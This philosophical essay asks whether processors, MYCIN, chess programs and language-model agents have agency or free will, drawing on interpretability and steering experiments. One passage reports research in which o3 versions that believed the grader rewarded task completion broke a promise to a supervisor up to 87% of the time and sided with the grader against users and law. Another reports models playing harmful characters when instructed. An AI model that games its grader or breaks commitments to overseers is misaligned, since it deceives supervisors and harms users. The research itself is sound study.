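A processor is the chip that carries out a program's instructions. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. One instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores on the chip, and another might save the result. The processor goes through the same cycle whether the numbers stand for wages, chess positions or colors on a screen. A processor by itself gives us no reason to answer yes to any of the five questions.

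### Looking for Donkey Kong in a chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies the standard methods of neuroscience to a processor, as if it were a brain, to test whether they reveal how it works. Engineers already know how the processor works, so the results can be checked.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A close variant of it ran the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation is exact enough to run the original games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment. No neuroscientist has equivalent data for a brain. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

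Neuroscientists often study what a brain region does by looking at what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the same to each transistor in turn. They forced it to stay on and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 transistors stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The other 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to one more than the total.)

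Calling any of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading, because they belong to circuits that do simple jobs such as adding, and one game happened to need a particular circuit during start-up when the others didn't.

Other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful:

- *Tuning:* A few transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. None of the five that Jonas and Kording show has any direct role in setting the brightness.
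- *Rhythms:* Activity averaged over regions of the chip looked much like brain waves. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- *Influence between regions:* A statistical method that tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another found some true connections. It also missed an obvious one in Pitfall, from the accumulator, which holds results, to the registers.
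- *Summaries of all the activity:* Boiling the activity of all 3,510 transistors down to six patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are important, but neither reveals what the chip is computing.

None of this led to the account engineering students learn, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions.

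The study is a good warning against inferring a part's function from the effects of removing it. It is weaker evidence about how far neuroscience can get. Jonas and Kording caution against generalizing from processors to brains, which are noisy, vastly more parallel, and a product of evolution. They also studied the chip only during start-up, with nobody playing. They think that lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which code was running, and that someone who already suspected the chip contained adders could have searched for them. Still, they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

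The study shows that a complete record of the low level may not reveal a higher level, even when we know there is one. It can't show whether brains have a similar level. Even if the methods had worked perfectly, they would have uncovered registers, adders and instructions, but no agent. The same transistors ran all three games, so the difference between Donkey Kong and the other two was in the program.

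### The bartender's script

In *Player One*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell describes watching his son play a video game. The son's character walked into a tavern, the bartender gave a stock greeting, and the game offered several possible replies. The boy had reasons for his choice. He was weighing quick action against more exploring, and he didn't want to lose what he had already won. The bartender, which the game controlled, wasn't choosing anything.

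Mitchell's reason is that the bartender's responses were completely determined by his programming. This is a claim about the software as well as the electronics. The console's program contains a script that pairs each situation with a response, and the bartender has no more options at that level than at the level of the circuits.

A better reason to deny that the game's bartender is an agent is that nothing in its script weighs one greeting against another. The fact that its programming determines what it says can't be the whole explanation, because a chess program's moves are also determined by its programming, and yet it compares them. If the game's designers added a random choice among ten greetings, the bartender would be less predictable but no more of an agent.

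Mitchell thinks living things differ from such characters because evolution and learning have given them criteria for what is good or bad for them, and because the meaning of a pattern of neural activity matters more than its exact details. He also thinks that people can examine and change their own goals, and that physics is indeterministic, which leaves the future open. Indeterminism does little to distinguish the boy from the bartender, since the console is made of the same kind of matter as the boy. The ability to examine one's own goals is more useful, because we can look for it in a machine.

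### One rule fires in MYCIN

An expert system stores specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. A famous early example is MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised physicians on treating infections. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes a version with 200 rules, which grew to almost 500 by 1978. Rule 037 reads roughly like this:

*If* an organism has not been identified with certainty and is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, *then* there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

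Suppose a physician has a sample from a patient but doesn't know which bacterium it contains. She tells the program that the stain is gram-negative and that the organism is a rod and aerobic. The program checks the rule's four conditions in order. All of them hold, so the rule "fires", and the program records enterobacteriaceae as the organism's class. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the physician had reported a round organism, the third condition would have failed and the program would have rejected the rule.

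MYCIN gets to this rule by working backwards from a single "goal rule", which is the same in every consultation. Under the goal rule, if some organism requires treatment, the program lists the drugs that might work and picks the best; otherwise, it reports that the patient needs no treatment. To find out whether an organism requires treatment, the program searches for rules that would settle the question, then for rules that would settle those rules' conditions, and so on. When it needs a laboratory result, or no rule can supply a fact, it prompts the physician for the information.

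The rules also rank treatments. If the organism is bacteroides, rule 060 recommends clindamycin and chloramphenicol (0.99 each), followed by erythromycin (0.57), tetracycline (0.28) and carbenicillin (0.27). But if the patient has meningitis, rule 145 excludes clindamycin and erythromycin, which leaves chloramphenicol at the top.

MYCIN therefore does much better than the bartender on the five questions. It represents the patient, the cultures, the organisms and the drugs, and it has something like a goal. It compares drugs using stored scores and exclusions, rather than by predicting what each would do to this patient. If the physician changes an answer, MYCIN's conclusions can change. But nothing in its rules could lead it to question the goal rule or look for a treatment they don't mention.

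It is harder to say whether calling MYCIN an agent helps. Shortliffe makes its reasoning easy to follow by paraphrasing it in the first person, as if the program were wondering what to ask next. But two flow charts in the same chapter, together with the rules, explain why MYCIN asks each question without mentioning what the program believes or wants. A physician who asks why MYCIN recommended chloramphenicol can get a full answer from the rules.

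A system does not have agency just because we describe it at the software level, since a program or rule base can be as fixed and agentless as the circuits it runs on. The same processor could run the bartender's script and then a chess program, and any difference in agency between them would come from the software.

### From chess to open-ended tasks

A chess program represents the board and compares moves by looking ahead. It replans after each of its opponent's moves, but its goal never changes and it considers only legal moves.

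An AI agent of 2026 typically consists of a language model, some tools, and a short program that runs the model repeatedly. Suppose a bank asks one to fix a loan program that wrongly declines people with two jobs. The agent reads the code and finds that the program counts only one salary. It considers changing the application form, but decides that adding up the salaries in the code would be simpler. When it makes the change, a test fails because another part of the program relies on the old figure. It undoes the change, writes a new plan, and continues like this for several hours.

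We could describe this system as a mechanism at more than one level. The short program that runs the model is easy to understand, but it explains almost nothing about which lines of code the agent changes. The language model performs billions of calculations for every word, and these determine the changes, but listing them would not explain to the bank why the agent gave up its first plan. We can explain that by saying that the agent wanted the tests to pass and learned that this change would break one. This explanation also supports predictions. For example, if the test server went down, we would expect the agent to look for another way to check its work.

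MYCIN's rules are both a complete description of the program and a readable explanation of its advice. The crucial difference is that the AI agent has no single description that is both complete and readable.

The bank gave the agent its goal, and the agent would have done nothing without being asked. List doesn't see this as an obstacle. He compares a system that acts only when prompted to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time, and attributes free will only to the active phases. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. He considers initiative a matter of degree.

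| System | Represents the world? | Has goals? | Compares options? | Revises its plans? | Does an agent description explain more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One temperature | A setting, at most | No | No | No |
| Bare processor | No | No | No | No | No |
| Scripted bartender | Hardly | No | No | No | No |
| MYCIN | Patient, organisms, drugs | One fixed goal rule | By stored scores | Conclusions only | A little, as a summary |
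| Chess program | The board | To win, always | Yes, by looking ahead | After every move | Disputed |
| AI agent | Much of its task | A given task, plus subgoals of its own | Yes | Yes, including its subgoals | Usually |

The entries for the AI agent describe how it works through a task, but some people still reject the words "goals" and "options" for it. Wong (2025) complains that researchers assume artificial systems are agents without asking how this is possible. The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that they are agents but denies that they understand or intend anything, according to a lecture summary in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*. If he is right, they fail List's requirement of *intentional* agency. The agent's written plans don't settle the matter, since they might not reflect any stable state inside the language model.

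Whether AI systems like this are also general intelligences is a separate question. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, whom List quotes, expect people will one day recognize the leading language models as the first true examples. Breadth matters in the table mainly because a system that can do many things has more options to compare and more ways to recover when a plan fails. A narrow system could still be an agent within its domain.

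### Where the tests disagree

The chess program is the most contested case. List would attribute free will to a system only if viewing it as a choice-making agent gives a *clearly superior* explanation to not doing so. He thinks the chess program fails this test. We can treat each position on the board as a state, and the program as a rule that takes each state to exactly one next state. This description seems to explain its play equally well without mentioning choices. He excludes the thermostat for the same reason.

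McCarthy, by contrast, grants the chess program a minimal kind of free will, because his test depends on how a system works, not on which explanation of it is best.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define agency relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features we choose to observe. At a given level, an agent must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections is adaptable if we observe only which messages it blocks, because its rules seem to change from week to week. If we also observe the stored numbers and the learning procedure, all of its behaviour follows a single fixed rule, so it is not adaptable at that level.

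Two people can therefore disagree about a system without either being wrong. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to reach a stricter conclusion, that a system running on an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent when viewed from its designer's level. Floridi and Sanders separate agency from free will, which they think requires special internal states that only humans and perhaps superhuman beings have. List thinks the disagreement here is smaller than it might seem, because Floridi and Sanders also say that some artificial agents could have chosen differently.

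*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that four choices determine whether a system counts as an agent: where we draw its boundary, which variables we treat as causes, what counts as pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. For example, the notes and test results used by the bank's AI agent are part of its memory if we draw the boundary around the whole arrangement, but part of its environment if we draw it around the language model alone.

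*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. It instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing, and holds that only systems capable of the highest can be agents. The objection doesn't follow from frame-dependence alone, because a quantity can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. An object's speed depends on the frame, for example, but everyone who uses the same frame measures the same speed. However, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* calls the choices behind a frame arbitrary, and if they are, there is no reason to prefer a frame in which the AI agent is an agent over one in which it isn't.

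Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, proposes a very different test, under which an agent has free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately replace it with a random one. He compares an agent without this ability to an accounting program. By this standard, adding a random-number generator to a chess program could give it free will, so the test faces the luck objection.

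### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison of explanations into a calculation. A "device" responds to its inputs according to a fixed pattern, and an "agent" acts to achieve a goal. Let *D* be the probability of the observed behavior if the system is a device, averaged over many possible devices. Let *G* be the same for an agent, averaged over possible goals. If both were equally likely to begin with, then by Bayes' rule:

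P(agent | behavior) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The possible devices move based only on their previous move and what is directly in front of them. The possible agents head for one of the balloons and sometimes make mistakes.

When the triangle went around in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was favored by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was favored by about 940 to one. That rose to almost 100,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because simple reactions would hardly ever have brought it there, even by a clumsy route. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although we might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls.

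Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat as a borderline case because the device description, "heat when it's too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature near the setting". They think the case for an agent description is much stronger for the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching through future positions. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win", is very short.

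McCarthy's test would give a different result, because without the search nothing compares the consequences of different moves. The probability test measures only behavior, so it is a reasonable test of whether a system acts *as if* it had a goal, but not of whether it has options in McCarthy's sense.

The result also depends on which hypotheses the observer starts with. In one run, the triangle seemed to head for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. For this same path, the device explanation was more probable if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, but the agent explanation was much more probable if the observer allowed for changes. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the probability as subjective.

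### Does the line move with the explainer?

List's test faces a similar problem. He grants that if an AI system is so complex that non-intentional explanations are infeasible in practice, we may have reason to attribute free will to it. But what is feasible depends on who is explaining. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who can work out a chess program's next move by following its electronics. Someone less powerful could predict the move by running a copy of the program, while an ordinary chess player could only rule out obvious blunders. If free will depended on the best explanation *available*, the bank's AI agent could lose it when somebody built a faster computer, and human beings might never have had it from the Martians' point of view.

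List replies that explanatory success is only evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't make them able to. Similarly, the success of theories that include gravity is evidence that gravity exists, but gravity existed before physicists thought of it. On this view, a faster computer could change our evidence about the AI agent without changing the agent itself.

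This is a good answer to the objection that agency depends on who is observing. But evidence of agency shouldn't depend too heavily on our own limitations. If we call something an agent because its mechanism is too complicated for us, the label may reflect our limits more than the thing itself. The weather is also too complicated to calculate exactly, but that isn't evidence that it makes choices.

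List therefore needs a way to compare explanations that even the Martians could use. *Agents and Devices* suggests one. If we ignore computing time, the shortest description of a system as a device need never be much longer than its description as an agent, because the device description can include a general program for pursuing goals. Such a description still contains the goal, so this result helps the critic less than it first seems to. We should instead ask whether a short and accurate description can leave the goal out altogether, as it can for the thermostat.

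A non-agential explanation of the chess program probably can't do as well as an agential one, because the rule that takes each position to the next is either an astronomically long table or a formula that refers to the program's scoring of positions. List half concedes this in a footnote, where he says one might argue that we haven't really eliminated choice if we need the original scoring function to state the rule. This is a serious problem for his claim that the non-agential explanation does just as well.

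*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition from earlier work that gives us another test that doesn't depend on the explainer. Agents are systems that would change how they act if they were aware that their actions affected the world differently. Suppose an electrician miswires a thermostat so that turning on the heating cools the room. The thermostat will keep cooling the room, however cold it gets, because it can't take in the change. Until someone edited its rules, MYCIN would keep recommending a drug that had stopped working. If we tell the bank's AI agent that the command for running tests now deletes customer records, we can expect it to stop using that command.

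The chess program falls in between. If a programmer changes the part that generates legal moves so that knights move differently, the program will choose different moves to reach the same goal, with no change to its scoring. But it can't discover the new rule itself. McCarthy's view that the program has a minimal kind of free will fits this behavior better than List's view that it has none, though List could accommodate it, since he allows that free will may come in degrees.

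## Where in a language model would the agent be?

If a language model contains an agent, the best candidate is a running system that tracks a goal and a situation from one step to the next. The chips, the network's neurons and the code that picks each word are weaker candidates. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change something in a model and observe what it does next, and the results are mixed.

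A language model's neurons are software, so "software" and "neurons" are not two separate options here. Unlike a neuron in a brain, which is a cell, an artificial neuron is a number. A program calculates it by multiplying other numbers by stored *weights*, adding up the results and applying a simple function to the total. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. No part of the chip is the neuron, since one chip can calculate thousands of neurons in turn, and a different make of chip can calculate the same ones.

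### Six places to look

We might look for beliefs and goals at several levels between the chips and the bank's AI agent, which repairs a loan program. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many have several unrelated functions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) therefore examines *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to one concept, such as Texas. The assistant character is at a higher level. Companies first train a model to continue all kinds of text, which lets it play many characters, and then train it to play a helpful assistant.

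| Level | What might count as a belief | What might count as a goal | What might count as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Weights and neurons | Stored knowledge, such as the capital of Texas | A tendency left by training | Nothing, since each neuron takes the one value its inputs give it |
| Features | An active pattern that stands for a fact and affects later steps | A pattern that stands for a result and guides the steps towards it | Patterns for two possible results, active together |
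| Picking a word | Nothing beyond the probabilities | Nothing | Each word with a real chance of coming next |
| Assistant character | What the character asserts and acts on consistently | To be helpful and honest | To answer, refuse or ask a question |
| Whole agent, with memory and tools | A finding in its notes that guides later work | To make the tests pass | To change the code or the application form |

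These levels don't form a strict hierarchy, because picking a word is a step in the process rather than a level, and the whole agent includes things outside the network, such as a file of notes. The standards in the table are also loose enough that a thermostat's setting would count as a goal, so we need evidence that these states function as beliefs and goals.

### Picking the next word

At each step, the network gives a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word), and a few lines of ordinary code pick one. Suppose the bank's agent has written "The simplest fix is to change the", and the network gives "code" a probability of 0.6 and "form" 0.4. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, then writes "code" if the number is below 0.6 and "form" otherwise.

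A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much chance affects the choice of token. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5, the probability of "code" is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69. At *T* = 2, it is about 0.55. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so it writes "code" every time.

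On List's account, setting the temperature to zero would not take free will away. It makes the agent more predictable, but List doesn't think free will requires unpredictability. His friends know that he dislikes alcohol and can predict that he won't order it, but he still has a choice when he enters a restaurant.

It also doesn't close the agent's future in his sense. At a temperature of zero, the weights and the exact text so far determine the next word. But an agent-level description covers what the agent has found out and what it wants, not how it worded its notes. "The salary check has a bug" and "There is a bug in the salary check" record the same belief but might lead to different fixes. A critic could reply that the exact wording belongs in the agent's history, because its notes are the nearest thing it has to thoughts. Its future would then be open only where something from outside,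 such as a test result or a message, could change what it does.

Setting the temperature to zero would not give a model free will either. A model that always continues "Once upon a" with "time" is reliable, but its reliability doesn't give it a goal. Raising the temperature only adds randomness, and many draws don't affect what the agent does. If the two candidates had been "code" and "program", the agent would have made the same change to the same file whichever word was drawn.

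In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) attributed a compatibilist form of free will to language models, even with the temperature set to zero so that chance could not affect the answers. The main evidence was that a model adjusted its moral judgments when a personal relationship or social pressure was added to a dilemma. Its answers therefore depend on morally relevant details. But a model that had only learned how people's answers shift in such cases would make the same adjustments, so we need to know more about what happens inside the model.

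### Does anything inside count as a belief?

One reason for doubt is that a model may give different users inconsistent answers, or change its answer when a question is reworded. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce text that fits the statistics of their training data without any stable view of the world.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, whom List quotes, reply that training for prediction could produce beliefs as a by-product. Nobody trains people to have accurate beliefs for their own sake either, but someone who has to get from Prague to Toronto will do better with an accurate map of the world, and a model that has to predict text about such journeys might too. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Their argument gives a reason to think models might have beliefs, though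 a model might also predict well by using many shortcuts.

A model may contain information that it doesn't use, so researchers intervene to test whether the information affects the output. One method is to add a *steering vector*, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a small offset to the model's internal representations, and see whether the output changes as expected. This applies the test for a difference-making cause inside the network.

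Lindsey and colleagues ran such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their analysis suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

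The same study has an example that looks more like a plan. Asked to continue a poem after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading up to "habit" instead. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. In one poem where they varied the timing, the injection worked only at the line break.

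This is fairly close to what McCarthy asked for. The model represents two possible endings in advance, and the one it uses shapes the words before it. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of their other interventions needed unnaturally strong signals, in one case activating features at six times their usual level. The Texas features may also be only a step in a calculation, whereas people's beliefs usually last longer and can serve many different goals.

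Any belief about a situation also implies something about the next word, so changing the belief might work only because it changes the prediction directly. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this by steering a model's internal estimate of its situation in a direction that leaves the next-word prediction unchanged. The steering still had a distinctive effect on the model's representations, which suggests that the estimate is more than a prediction of one word.

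### Walking into walls

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had much less success with steering. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, a text map of a nine-by-nine maze. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. From the network's activity late in the reasoning, they could predict fairly well how settled the model was on a move. But steering that activity towards a particular move produced the move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the whole internal state over the last 12 tokens with one from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

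Changing the written reasoning worked far better. The researchers pasted part of the reasoning from one decision into another that had led to a different move. The model then gave the move from the pasted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move 0.13 to 0.17. In another test, they added one sentence asserting that the model's second-favorite move was correct. The model switched every time if it had been less than 70% sure of the move it would otherwise have made, and 62.5% of the time even if it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time.

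In this model, the written reasoning is a much better control variable than the internal states that Okcu and colleagues targeted. This is some reason to count the text as part of the agent, along with the network. But it also counts against the idea that beliefs about the maze control the moves, because an agent with the map in front of it should not so easily accept a different one. In three cases, the model correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and moved into it anyway. Its preferred move changed 682 times while it was reasoning, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its reports about the maze becoming right or wrong.

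The three wall cases are examples and don't establish how often such cases occur. Okcu and colleagues also point out that the failed edits don't show that the model ignores the information, since other edits might have worked. Still, this is a small model in a simple maze, which a system with real control over its actions should have found easy.

### What the grader wants

An experiment that changed what models believed about the people and programs judging them gives better evidence that beliefs and goals steer behavior. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scores well. A trained model might do what its developers intend or what it believes the grader will reward. Both usually lead to the same behavior, so we can't tell which it is doing just by watching it.

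*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated them by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI systems behave, so the copies could not imitate an example. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, in a task where keeping the promise meant failing.

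The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. This is how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Other tests concerned beliefs about trivial points of coding style, such as a belief that the grader preferred single quotation marks while users preferred double ones. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, training made little difference.

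For the late version, this is close to what List means by causal control, since the behavior changes with the belief while the task stays the same. The belief alone can't explain the result, because a model with the same beliefs that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership would have done the opposite in both cases. We also have to suppose something like a goal of satisfying the grader, which explains both the broken promises and the quotation marks.

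Training on documents changes many weights at once, so the experiment doesn't show which internal state was responsible. Both early copies broke their promises less often than before training on the documents, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. On two of the four main coding tests, the trend towards the grader was small or uncertain. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right target in most tests, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

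Some support also comes from inside a network. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Fable 5, in which steering against the model's representation of a grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its score in training.

### A character that changes with the conversation

If such goals belong to the assistant character, we would expect the character to be reasonably stable. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how stable it is in three models whose weights anyone can download. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the network's activity for each role. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the ordinary assistant.

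Steering along this axis changed which character the model played. When a system prompt assigned Qwen 3 32B the role of a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. With some steering away from the assistant, it replied that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. So the character corresponds to something in the network that affects what the model writes, and is not just a label that observers apply to the output.

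But ordinary conversation can move it too. In simulated conversations, the models mostly stayed in the assistant character when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away from it when the conversation resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. When instructed to play a harmful character, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with less than 5% when asked the same questions without those instructions.

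People also behave differently at work and at home, but they rarely change their name and place of birth because of how someone phrased a question. If a model's apparent goals last only as long as its current role, the character is a poor place to look for a lasting agent. The character might still be an agent for the length of a conversation, especially one about code, where it stays fairly steady. Newer models may also be more stable than these three. In two of the models, Lu and colleagues kept the network's activity from moving too far from the assistant character, which cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing the models' abilities.

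We can't settle the matter by asking the model, because its explanations may not match its internal process. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. In the maze experiment, too, the model's preference had almost always settled before it stated a choice in its reasoning, typically by 523 tokens.

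Self-reports can still be accurate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers injected a known concept into a model's internal activity, and in some situations the model detected it and named it correctly. List's conditions also don't require a system to explain itself accurately. But the mismatches undermine a model's account of its reasons as evidence that those reasons controlled what it did.

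### Does Voyager have free will?

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argues that some AI agents already meet all three of List's conditions. His main example, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Martela claims that the only workable way to explain its behavior is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that it has "functional" free will, which we attribute to a system when we can't understand or predict it otherwise. (List accepts the general approach but not the label. For him, free will exists only at the agent level, so there is no "physical" free will to contrast it with.)

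*Voyager*, the paper that introduced the system, describes three main parts. A curriculum proposes tasks meant to make Voyager explore as much as possible. A library stores programs for skills that Voyager has learned. A third part repeatedly prompts the language model GPT-4 for code, runs the code in the game, and returns any errors to GPT-4 until a check confirms that the task is done.

If the curriculum proposes making a stone pickaxe, Voyager meets the condition of intentional agency fairly well. It has a target, information about what it is carrying, and a way of correcting itself when the code fails. There is also a good case that it meets the condition of causal control. If we replaced the task with catching a fish, we would expect Voyager to write code for fishing, and if we worded the pickaxe task differently, we would still expect a pickaxe. The loan program's income threshold also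 passes these two tests of causal control, but the program can't detect that a refusal has failed to achieve its purpose and try something else.

Alternative possibilities are harder to establish. Voyager could carry out many different tasks, but it treats GPT-4 as a black box, so we can't tell from watching it play whether anything compared the pickaxe with a fishing trip before proposing the pickaxe. Someone could look for competing plans in a language model's features, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit" and "habit". Martela said in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* that we have to judge free will from the outside, but that is less true of language models than it used to be.

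Martela's claim that no other explanation is workable is too strong for Voyager's behavior as a whole. Voyager keeps looking for new things because its designers built a curriculum that maximizes exploration, and that explanation doesn't mention what Voyager wants. The claim is more convincing for particular actions, such as Voyager's return for more stone after its code failed. Martela's second example, an assassin drone called Spitenik, adds little because it is fictional and has whatever abilities its description gives it.

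Martela also thinks his conclusion applies broadly to current agents that use language models. That seems reasonable for agents built like Voyager, but not for the language model alone. Voyager stores its skills and current task outside GPT-4, so they would remain if someone replaced GPT-4 with another model halfway through making the pickaxe. Deleting them and keeping GPT-4 would leave very little of Voyager.

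### One set of weights, many conversations

A company can run thousands of conversations at once with the same weights. Suppose the bank has two agents that use the same model, and only one has learned that the test server is down. If the weights were the agent, a single agent would both believe and not believe that the server was working. It is more natural to say there are two agents, each with its own task and its own record of what has happened. This fits List's view that free will belongs to the agent that a computer implements, not to the computer.

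Interventions support the same division. Editing the first agent's notes may change its next step, but it won't change the second agent's. Retraining the weights, as Højmark and colleagues did, changes how both behave. Some dispositions and general beliefs are therefore common to every conversation, while beliefs about the current situation are specific to one conversation.

This also weakens the objection from inconsistent answers, since two users who get contradictory replies may have been dealing with two agents that disagree. The objection still counts against treating the weights or the assistant character as a single agent. It also applies when, within a single conversation, the model contradicts itself or changes its answer because of an irrelevant difference in wording.

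A team of copies raises the question of whether the team is an agent as well. List argues that companies and other well-organized groups can be agents and arguably meet his conditions for free will. Ten copies working separately on ten files would not be a group of that kind. But suppose three copies work together on the loan program and have read different parts of it:

| | Is the bug in the code? | Is the code safe to change? | So should we change it? |
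|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team settles the first two questions by majority vote and acts on the results, it will change the code, although two of the three copies would have left it alone. We can't explain this by what most of the copies wanted, so we have to mention the team's own conclusions and how it reached them. A voting rule is not enough to make the team an agent, but a team that also kept a shared plan and revised it when tests failed would be a serious candidate, alongside its members.

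Copying also allows an experiment that nobody can run on a person. We could save the bank's agent just before it chooses between changing the code and changing the form, then restart it a hundred times from that point. If it changed the code 60 times and the form 40 times, both actions would have been possible given everything it had found out and wanted, though the variation between runs might come only from the random draws. We could then add to its notes that another department relies on the form, and run it a hundred more times. If it now almost always left the form alone, and adding an irrelevant fact of the same length made no difference, we would have good evidence that its reasons controlled its choice.

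## Does the brain have a software level?

The brain probably has no software level like a computer's, because nobody can separate a program in the brain from the tissue that runs it. But List's argument requires only an agent level, and the case for one doesn't depend on brains being like computers.

### Where the comparison fails

If the bank moves its loan program to a server with a different make of processor, the program will decline the same applicants as before. Engineers worked hard to make this possible. They treat every voltage as a 0 or a 1, so small differences between chips don't matter. They store programs in memory, separate from the circuits that run them, and write programs that translate software for each kind of processor.

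Brains don't separate memory from processing. Neurons pass signals to each other across junctions called synapses. The strength of a synapse helps determine what the receiving neuron does next, and changes in that strength also store much of what a person has learned.

Combining memory and processing wouldn't by itself prevent a brain from being copied. A language model's weights also combine the two, yet a company can copy them to thousands of machines because each weight is a number in a file. The strength of a synapse depends on the chemistry and shape of the junction and on which two cells it connects, and it is not recorded as a number anywhere. No other brain has the same cells in the same places. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for computation so closely tied to one piece of hardware that it is lost when that hardware fails.

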